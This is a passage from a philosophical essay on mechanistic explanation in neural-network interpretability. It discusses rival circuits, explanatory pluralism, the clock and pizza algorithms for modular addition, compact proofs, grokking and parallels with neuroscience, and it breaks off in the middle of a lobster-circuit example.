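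On the name task, the low score between GPT-2 and Pythia agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the high scores within each family are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

However, the method can't settle the dispute about rival circuits, because Sun and Toneva need to know which components lie outside the circuit to make the altered copies. Those components would be very different for each of Chen and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits. It would be useful to know whether starting from a different circuit changes the scores.

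### From many circuits to no mechanism

These results might seem to show that language models have no mechanisms for such tasks. The argument would go like this:

1. Many different circuits for the same behaviour pass the tests.
2. A circuit that passes the tests is a complete account of how the network produces the behaviour.
3. The accounts are incompatible.
4. If the evidence supports incompatible accounts equally, there is no fact about which is right.
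5. So the network has no mechanism for the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues do not go as far as this conclusion. They think that each circuit is meaningful and causally relevant, but that none is the only mechanism. The stronger argument fails, but it is still worth examining.

The first premise is true of the tests in common use, although stricter definitions of the behaviour reduce the number of rivals.

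The second premise is false. Most of these tests remove everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit can still do the task. This shows what a set of components can do alone, which may differ from what it does inside the network. For example, Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit has just three connections, from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time.

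The head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. In the three-connection circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it has to attend equally to every position. The wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right name only once, so the head will tend to lower the wrong name's score more, which is probably how the circuit gets the answer. The full model doesn't use this method. There, the same head attends mostly to the right name and makes the correct answer slightly less likely.

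The third premise is true only of some accounts. An explanation that cites a person's left kidney doesn't contradict one that cites the right, even though they share no parts. Both are incomplete descriptions of a mechanism with a spare part. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits are compatible for a different reason, because they appear to contain different sets of connections that serve the same computation.

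Chen and colleagues' two large circuits, however, are not independent mechanisms that can each take over from the other, the way two kidneys can. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

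Their argument that no part of the core is essential also depends on how one defines the task. When they removed all three connections of the smallest circuit from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded these connections from the search, they found no circuit more than 80% accurate. They found good circuits without these connections only after they separated sentences by the order of the names. This may mean that the model handles the two kinds of sentence differently, in which case "choosing the right name" covers two phenomena and each needs its own explanation.

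The fourth premise is mistaken, because other evidence may distinguish explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Some rival interpretations may be like that, but most rival circuits imply different results when someone removes a particular connection or inserts an activation from another prompt. Researchers can run these experiments on a neural network as often as they like.

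The argument therefore fails, but a weaker one is sound. If many circuits pass a test, passing it is not enough to show that a circuit is the mechanism. Finding only one such circuit is also no reason to assume that the others would explain the behaviour in the same way.

### What pluralism has to rule out

Many interpretability researchers write as if a network had one true decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, speak of "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues reject this assumption and defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. The best decomposition for controlling a network's outputs may not be the best for predicting how it will generalise or for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction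 and intervention.

This is persuasive when explanations differ in how much detail they give. "The network adds x and y, then adds z" and "the network adds all three numbers" can both be true, because the second just leaves out the subtotal. Geiger and colleagues make this precise by showing that any alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. If these operations turn one explanation into another, the two explanations don't conflict, and we can use whichever suits our purpose.

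Pluralism about purposes doesn't reconcile the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because those explanations share a purpose and all concern the same behaviour of the same network, at a similar level of detail. In the addition example, if one researcher thinks a location holds x + y and another thinks it holds y + z, the first expects an answer of 13 and the second expects 16 from the same experiment. They can't both be right about those inputs, whatever they want the explanation for. A pluralist can accept that the network uses one subtotal for some inputs and the other for the rest, as Pîslar and colleagues suggest, but this is a third hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

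Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict and control the network. They mention a dispute about interchange interventions that may work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Such an explanation may be all an engineer needs, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network produces its answers without interference. Usefulness can help us choose between true explanations, but it can't make up for describing a process that doesn't normally take place.

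A pluralist should also reject an explanation that fits an untrained network as well as a trained one, since it can't explain what the network has learned. Nor should a pluralist count circuits as separate explanations if they differ only because of the order in which a program checked the heads or how it broke ties. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that most runs select. This removes much of the noise but could also discard a real alternative route that only a few runs find, so researchers need to test the rarer connections before dismissing them.

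## Which omissions an explanation can survive

Even a true explanation leaves things out, so we need a way to tell which omissions ruin it and which do no harm.

### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve a mechanistic explanation, in reply to critics who accused the new mechanists of believing that every extra detail does. *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohar, 2018) quotes their definitions. In their view, we always explain a contrast: why P happened rather than P′. The complete mechanism for that contrast contains every factor constitutively relevant to it and nothing else. A model that includes more of those factors explains the contrast better, other things being equal. Incomplete models can still explain, because otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody would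 ever have explained anything.

Kohar objects that this produces too many mechanisms. A car going 90 km/h might have been going 88, or 80, or standing still, and each contrast would need its own mechanism. He would keep one mechanism per phenomenon and use the contrast to choose which parts of it to mention when answering a particular question. This seems right, and it keeps what is useful in Craver and Kaplan's proposal.

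*Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) gives a positive reason for leaving out detail. Scientists can sometimes explain how a system behaves by describing only which parts affect which, ignoring what the parts are. The paper's example is network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in cells. In one such pattern, protein X switches on protein Y, and either of them can keep Z switched on. When X disappears, Y lingers, so Z stays on for a while. The explanation works for any three substances connected this way.

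Craver and Kaplan could accept this, because the chemistry of the three proteins makes no difference to whether Z stays on for a while. But it does affect how long, so to explain why Z stays on for an hour rather than ten minutes, we have to say how quickly Y breaks down. The two sides therefore agree that an omission is harmless when the omitted detail makes no difference to the phenomenon as specified. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, go further and argue that even an ideally complete explanation involves abstraction, because to explain something general, we have to pick out the components and relations that produce it in every case.

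The rule is useful only if researchers specify the phenomenon first. Otherwise they could excuse any gap by redefining what they were trying to explain.

### Adding on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition are a good place to apply the rule, because researchers have analysed them down to the weights. In modular addition, numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so with P = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2.

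Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with P = 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles:

1. The embedding, which converts each token into its starting vector, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k is the frequency.

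2. The attention heads and MLP combine these into

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results.

Take 3 + 4 with P = 5 and k = 1. Each step round the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The two formulas in step 2 give −0.81 and 0.59, which is the point at 144°, the position of 2. The last two steps give these scores:

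| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second frequency matters because it separates the right answer from its neighbours. With P = 113 and only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

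The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions from the neurons' activations, the loss (a measure of error, where lower is better) rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value.

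A weighted sum of five cosines also does the task better than the network, with about a fifth of the loss. This explanation must therefore omit something that makes the network slightly worse. The omission is harmless if the phenomenon to be explained is that the network adds correctly, but it matters if the phenomenon is the exact probability the network gives each answer, because the five cosines account for only 95% of the variation in the logits.

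### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the architecture or training settings can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for addition. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". They also showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes.

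A pizza network places the numbers on a circle too, but then it averages the two points instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. With P = 5, three kinds of pair add up to 2:

| Pair | Angles | Angle of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, at either 72° or 252°, and doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2. But the signal is weak when the midpoint is close to the centre, as it is for 0 + 2, so the network relies on other frequencies to compensate. At k = 2, for example, the midpoint for 0 + 2 is 0.81 from the centre.

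In a pizza network, unlike a clock network, the score for the right answer at any one frequency depends on the distance between a and b, so researchers can tell the two algorithms apart. "The network adds numbers as angles on a circle" is true of both and explains why they get the right answer, but it doesn't explain why a pizza network is less certain about some pairs than others.

Neither description explains how the MLP does its part. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a formula that multiplies sines and cosines in pairs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. But these formulas, like the powers in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, describe measured curves without explaining them. The formulas use multiplication, while a neuron in this network can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero.

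Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how such neurons double an angle in pizza networks. They showed that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. In its simplest form, with x as the angle of the midpoint, the relevant identity is

∫ ReLU(cos(x − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2x)

where φ runs once round the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ. Its activation is ReLU(cos(x − φ)), its output weight supplies cos(2φ), and the product gives the height of one rectangle. Without the ReLU the integral would be zero, so setting negative numbers to zero is what makes the doubling possible.

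### Turning an explanation into a proof

When researchers ablate whatever their explanation omits, they learn the effect only on the inputs they try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the network's real accuracy.

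Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no time. Explanations are useful between these extremes because they let a researcher deal with many inputs at once.

Suppose a network has to pick the larger of two digits. A researcher shows from the weights that an attention head gives the larger digit a lead of 2 points for each unit of difference, and that everything else in the network can reduce this lead by at most 3 points. The network must then be right whenever the digits differ by 2 or more, and it can't be wrong when they are equal. Of the 100 possible pairs, 18 differ by exactly 1, so the researcher has proved an accuracy of at least 82%. If further work shows that the rest of the network can reduce the lead by at most 1 point, the proven accuracy rises to 100%.

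Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, using 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. In a real network these may largely cancel, but a proof must allow for them all adding up. A loose bound can therefore mean either that the explanation omits something important or that nobody can yet prove the omission harmless.

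Others have extended the method, though only to small networks. Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that combine permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs took about a third as long as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for just under half of the networks. They could not get useful bounds from earlier explanations of the same task, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two of those explanations contradicted each other. Yip and colleagues developed their account of the MLP for a similar purpose, because MLPs were the main barrier to shorter proofs for small transformers. Applying the method to a language model would be much harder, since it would be difficult even to state what counts as a correct answer to every possible prompt.

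### Four kinds of omission

Researchers most often leave out components whose effects are small. They should test these omissions together, because small effects can add up or hide one another, as happens with the MLPs in GPT-2 small on the name task. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition passes this test. They broke the network's logits down into 12,769 wave components, deleted all but 40 at once, and found that the loss fell by 70%.

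Nanda and colleagues also ignored the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP. Removing it leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the loss three to four times as large. The network then gives the right answer a probability of roughly 99.9999% instead of 99.99998%. An explanation of how the network adds can therefore leave out this connection, unless it is also meant to account for the exact probabilities.

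When an explanation leaves out untested inputs, researchers don't know whether the omission matters. Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every pair of numbers, so their explanation has almost no such gap. The account of the name circuit covers 15 sentence templates, and omitting other sentences doesn't weaken it unless someone uses it to explain how GPT-2 chooses names in general. A compact proof covers every input within its stated range, including untested ones, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that range.

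An explanation can often treat a component as a unit and ignore its inner workings, but not when that component does what we are trying to explain. Replacing an MLP with any other device that gives the same output for every input it receives would not change the network's answers. The same is true of the whole network, though, and treating that as one unit would explain nothing. "The MLP doubles the angle" is enough to explain why the network answers 2 rather than 3, but not how a network that only adds and sets negative numbers to zero can double an angle. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed leave out too much to explain induction, because they don't show how the network computes its attention patterns. An explanation can nearly always leave out the transistors that carry out the arithmetic.

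### Leaving out the training history

Two networks with identical weights will give identical answers, whatever their histories. A constitutive explanation of how a network adds can therefore omit how it learned to add. But we need the history to explain why the network uses the clock algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm, or rather than memorising every answer. That explanation is etiological, as is one of how children develop the capacity to recall past events, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example.

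Modular addition is well studied because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered grokking after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

Nanda and colleagues found that the change is less sudden than it looks. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), their main network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric algorithm, although its performance on new pairs hardly improved. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the memorised answers disappeared and performance on new pairs rose sharply. The likely cause is weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions that work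 with smaller ones. The networks did not grok this task without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits.

Nanda and colleagues followed the algorithm's formation by tracking how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They could do this only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, so the etiological explanation depended on the constitutive one.

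A network might also reach the same algorithm by another route. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes that restricting the architecture to make memorising harder will let networks skip the long first stage. If these networks learned the clock algorithm, the same constitutive explanation would apply, but we would need a new account of how they learned it.

These are histories of particular networks on one task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the case for a general theory of training, which it names "learning mechanics". Training follows an explicit rule:

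new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η sets the size of each step, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Researchers can also record every weight at every step. The difficulty is therefore complexity rather than lack of access. The proposed theory would predict broad statistics of training and of the representations that result, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Its proponents expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

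The cited progress includes exact solutions for simplified networks and laws that relate performance to scale. This is good evidence that training has regularities, but weaker evidence that a theory of averages will explain how particular mechanisms form. Such a theory might explain why networks learn to add using a few frequencies, but it seems less likely to explain why one network learned to use 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

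### Simplicity and unification

The rule about omissions applies to a single explanation, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between rival explanations. They list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and think interpretability researchers neglect several of them, including simplicity and unification. They consider compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of these virtues. Jaburi worked on the permutation proofs with Wu, however, and so is not a neutral judge.

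They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: how few things an explanation mentions, how short it is, and how short a computer program could generate it. Length depends on the vocabulary available. Networks trained to multiply, for example, seemed to use a much messier method than those trained to add, with every frequency involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from using the wrong kind of frequency analysis. With P = 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2:

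1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², 3 = 2³

and the powers start again after four steps. To multiply 3 by 4, we add the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5, which is the same as 1, so the answer is 2. Once researchers relabel the numbers by their exponents, the network turns out to be adding on a circle, with only a few frequencies. The network was the same all along, and only the description became simpler.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure unification by how much an explanation connects observations that would otherwise be separate. Suppose an explanation implies that two neurons are either both periodic or both not, with equal probability. The chance that both are periodic is then 50%, whereas it would be 25% if each neuron had the same 50% chance independently. The ratio is 2, and unification is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the observations the explanation predicts. The trigonometric account does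 well by this standard because it connects repeating patterns in the embedding, the attention heads, the neurons and the logits.

The analysis of modular addition also extends to other systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the analysis to study other mathematical operations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions networks find.

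The virtues can conflict with Craver and Kaplan's view of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that no small change would improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If an extra detail raises the first term by 2 and the second by 3, the explanation is better without it. For Craver and Kaplan, adding the detail would be an improvement as long as it was relevant and nothing else changed. We can accept both if we keep two questions apart. A relevant detail that costs too much to include is still missing from the explanation, even when leaving it out is sensible.

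Relevance should also come before simplicity when we choose between explanations. The clock is arguably the simpler algorithm, and it predicts the right answer to every sum, but it would be the wrong explanation of a pizza network. Preferring a more unified explanation carries a similar risk. An abstract algorithm that covers both kinds of network describes only what they have in common, so it can't explain why only one of them does worse when the midpoint falls near the centre of the circle.

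## Where the comparison with brains holds and where it fails

An explanation that covered both brains and neural networks would unify far more than one that covers two kinds of network that do addition, but it would carry the same risk. Most of the criteria for mechanistic explanation and many interpretability methods come from biology, so it matters how much brains and neural networks have in common.

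### Studying a network like an organism

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system the way biologists study organisms. Training gives the parts of a neural network their roles, and the designers rarely foresee those roles. So we can't explain the network as we normally explain an artefact, by asking its designers what each part is for.

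CLIP is a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary tests had not predicted this mistake, and highlighting the important pixels would show only that CLIP relied on the label. Researchers could explain the mistake once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Neuroscientists had already found similar neurons in people. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of the two fields, mention one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name.

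Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and others on how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The researchers grouped the neurons in the first five layers by what activates them, then followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. Neurons that respond to small striped patches feed neurons that respond to rough lines, and so on up to curves. To check whether the curve detectors were only recognising particular curved objects, the researchers showed the network artificial curves, and the detectors responded whatever the curve's colour or filling. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did.

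Biologists can rarely take that last step. The test is demanding because an account that left out something important would probably have produced a worse detector. But passing it shows only that the described steps are enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses those steps comes from tracing its connections.

Kästner and Crook see the similarity with biology in the overall research strategy, not in individual methods, but He and colleagues show that many of the methods also match.

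| In neuroscience | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| Decoding what a person sees from recorded activity | Training a classifier, or probe, on activations |
| Measuring which stimuli a neuron responds to | Collecting the inputs that most activate a neuron or feature |
| Damaging or silencing tissue | Ablation |
| Replacing activity from one condition with activity from another (rarely feasible) | Activation patching |

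Vilas and colleagues say that neuroscience and neural network interpretability differ, in principle, only at the level of implementation, since neuroscience studies opaque tissue and interpretability studies a more accessible virtual system. This is true of their aims, but a mechanism's parts, activities and organisation all belong to its implementation, so the difference affects most of what a mechanistic explanation describes.

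### Comparing the elements

He and colleagues stress that artificial neurons differ from biological ones. A biological neuron is a cell that exchanges chemicals with others and contains distinct functional units, whereas an artificial neuron only does simple arithmetic. A synapse also has its own chemistry and can change from one minute to the next, while a weight is a single number that stays the same after training.

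Attention heads have no obvious counterpart in the brain. For every new token, a head can read from an exact record of the model's state at each earlier position, and it isn't clear that any part of the brain has such a record. Angius and colleagues warn that "attention" in a transformer is not the psychological mechanism of the same name. The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from information retrieval, which attention heads resemble only loosely.

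Unlike attention heads, directions in activation space have a clear biological counterpart, even though researchers have to infer them and heads are explicit in the architecture. Hu and colleagues report that neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task from the combined activity of many neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details. Interpretability researchers usually regard single neurons that respond to several things as an obstacle. Neuroscientists call this "mixed selectivity" and consider it a possible explanation of why brains are so flexible.

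Brains and transformers differ in how their activities depend on time. Machamer et al. describe the steps of neurotransmission as having a rate and a duration as well as an order. In a transformer, only the order matters. A chip that runs at half the speed produces the same answer, but slowing half the neurons in a brain would disrupt a great deal. Brain circuits also contain loops, and He et al. mention evidence that these help people recognise partly hidden objects. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction only and can't return to an earlier layer until it starts on the next token.

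A brain may also respond differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and chemicals called neuromodulators can make one circuit do several jobs. A transformer's activations are repeatable unless someone deliberately adds randomness. But its components can also do different jobs in different contexts, as the induction heads do when GPT-2 small predicts a name.

The brain's organisation is largely spatial. Distant neurons can interact only if fibres connect them, and fibres take up space and use energy. One theory is that brains evolved specialised regions partly to save this energy. A transformer has no such constraint, because every layer reads from the same residual stream. We could shuffle all the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, without changing the output. He et al. suggest that functions may also be harder to localise in artificial networks because biological learning,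 if it relies more on local signals, may produce more separate modules. Some researchers have tried to encourage such modules by giving a network's units positions in an artificial three-dimensional space.

A transformer also reuses its weights at every position. Kästner and Crook make a similar point about image networks, which can apply one set of weights across the whole picture. In a brain, each neuron has to learn its own connections, even if its neighbours are learning to detect the same kind of edge elsewhere in the visual field. Because a transformer reuses its weights, "part" can mean either the head, which runs at every token, or what the head does at one token. Wang and colleagues' account of the name circuit relies on both meanings, since the name movers matter at the final "to" and not at "shop". Reuse also helps researchers, because someone who checks a head's weights learns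 about every position at once, while a neuroscientist who examines one edge-detecting neuron can't be sure that the next one works the same way.

The last element is function, meaning what a part is for. Biologists can often say that a part exists because it helped an animal's ancestors to survive. Evolution shaped the genes, development built the brain from them, and learning then adjusted it. A network's weights come from a single process that changes all of them to reduce one measure of error. Functions might seem easier to identify in a network, since engineers write down the objective, whereas neuroscientists have to guess what a brain region is for.

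A network's training objective is a limited guide to what the network learns to do. Angius and colleagues quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who points out that evolution only maximises fitness and yet produced seeing and flying. In an example from He and colleagues, engineers were wrong about what they had trained image classifiers to do. The classifiers had supposedly learned to recognise objects, but they relied heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant could therefore fool them.

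He and colleagues also suggest that the market forces and technical trends that determine which kinds of model engineers keep building are a looser counterpart to evolution. This might help explain why so many models are transformers, but not why a particular head copies names. Vilas and colleagues are right that ideas about evolution and learning do not transfer easily. A constitutive explanation does not need them, as long as it uses "function" in Cummins's sense.

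### Parts without a place

A mechanist might object that a network has no parts in the required sense. A transformer is a mathematical function, so its components lack the location, size and shape that a cell has. The computer that runs it has physical parts, but they are organised quite differently. A chip normally divides a large matrix multiplication among thousands of small arithmetic circuits, each of which may do a piece of one attention head's work and then a piece of another's, so no particular part of the chip corresponds to an induction head.

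Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers the objection that a network has no physical node for each unit, because it runs as a series of matrix operations except on special chips that imitate neurons. If a mechanistic explanation has to describe every relevant part without gaps, we would also need a blueprint of the computer.

In a footnote, Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware components. That can't be right for ordinary chips if it means that each neuron has its own component. The main reply is better. It relies on Gualtiero Piccinini's view that computation is medium-independent, meaning that the same computation can take place in gears, relays, transistors or magnets. The medium only needs enough distinguishable states that change according to the right rules. For example, a dial with five positions and a wire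 with five voltages could both do addition modulo 5, and one explanation would cover both.

Piccinini extends this to computers that exist only in theory, such as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. They too have parts with functions, and they relate to physical computers roughly as the triangles of geometry relate to triangular objects. This comparison is less helpful, because a mechanism has to cause something, which a geometrical triangle doesn't do.

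An explanation of a network is causal because a running copy of the network is a physical process. When researchers patch an activation, they change electrical charges in a memory chip, and as a result a different word appears on the screen. The activation is part of this process even though it has no permanent location in the hardware. Similarly, a bank's computers may move the record of a balance from one disk to another, but lowering the balance can still cause a payment to fail.

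However, an explanation that does without locations loses a source of evidence. Biologists can see a receptor under a microscope before they know what it does, so they have evidence apart from its function that it is a real unit. Similar evidence exists for heads and neurons, because their weights occupy definite places in the model's matrices. A feature from a sparse autoencoder lacks such evidence, which is another reason the case for it has to rest so heavily on its effects.

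Rabiza concludes that explanations of networks are mechanism sketches, because they leave out the hardware. This seems too harsh, because the hardware normally affects the model's answer only through small differences in rounding. If every explanation of a network is a sketch, we also can't use the word to distinguish an explanation that omits the transistors from one that omits the MLPs. Rabiza does mention cases where the hardware matters. If a self-driving car recognises a pedestrian too late because its processor is slow, no description of heads and features will explain the accident.

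### A chip studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

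They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and each game happens to need a slightly different set of them. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude from these results that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

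Other methods gave equally misleading results. How often some transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a visual neuron's firing might, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. A statistical method for inferring how regions influence one another got some connections right but missed an obvious one, from the accumulator (which holds the result of a calculation) to the registers (which store other values).

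Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and found real signals. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another showed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. But students of electrical engineering know far more about how a processor works. They can say that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, has an arithmetic unit combine the contents of two registers, and stores the result. They can then explain the arithmetic unit in terms of adders, the adders in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. None of Jonas and Kording's methods recovered this hierarchy.

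Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone will not explain the brain, and that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial systems they already understand. They warn against generalising freely from chips to brains, but most of the differences between the two should have made the chip easier to explain. The chip has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the chip always does the same thing in the same conditions.

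The experiment is a weaker objection to careful uses of these methods. Starting a video game is a poor choice of phenomenon because it involves many unrelated operations. Jonas and Kording admit that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also didn't exchange activity between two runs or follow a signal from one component to the next. Wang and colleagues did both to find the name circuit. The lesson applies most directly to researchers who name a component after the one task that ablating it impaired.

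The experiment is also relevant to the objection about hardware. Jonas and Kording damaged only simulated transistors, but their results still show which transistors the games depend on, regardless of which computer ran the simulation.

### What complete access is worth

Neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain works, which raises the worry that biology is a discouraging model. Kästner and Crook respond with three reasons to expect more success with networks. Researchers know a network's architecture, training method, training data and weights. They can perform any experiment they can think of, with perfect precision. They can also build networks that are easier to study.

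Jonas and Kording already had the first two advantages, or close equivalents, and still did not reach an explanation. Complete access removes some common sources of error, such as noisy recordings and undiscovered connections. It also lets researchers rerun exactly the same input with a single activation changed, which no neuroscientist can do. But researchers still have to work out which activation to change, and whether to look for neurons, heads or directions.

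Vilas and colleagues describe projects to map the brain's connections in great detail, in the hope that its organisation would emerge from the map. One critic said that these projects had "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues explain that circuits rarely correspond one to one with cognitive abilities, and that there are too many possible patterns to search without assumptions about what to look for. He and colleagues note that even a full map of the neurons in a tiny worm was not enough to explain its behaviour. Interpretability researchers already have this kind of map for a neural network, so they face the same difficulty from the start.

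Access is most valuable when someone has a definite hypothesis. Vilas and colleagues give an example from speech research. Psychologists had long thought that listeners must divide continuous sound into segments, which led neuroscientists to study rhythms in groups of neurons instead of the wiring of each circuit. A researcher with such a hypothesis about a network could test every step of it within days.

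Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the engineers' description of the chip, an advantage that interpretability researchers usually lack. Nobody has such a description of a language model, so a method can give a misleading answer without anyone noticing. Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and testing this on systems with a known design. Networks with hand-set weights are well suited to such tests.

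### One rhythm from many circuits

Neuroscientists have also learned not to assume that two brains produce the same activity in the same way. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in turn, in a cycle that lasts about a second and a half. In a simplified simulation with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses, they gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six. They also used 150 combinations of neurons with slightly different properties. The total number of circuits was

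5⁴ × 6³ × 150 = 20,250,000

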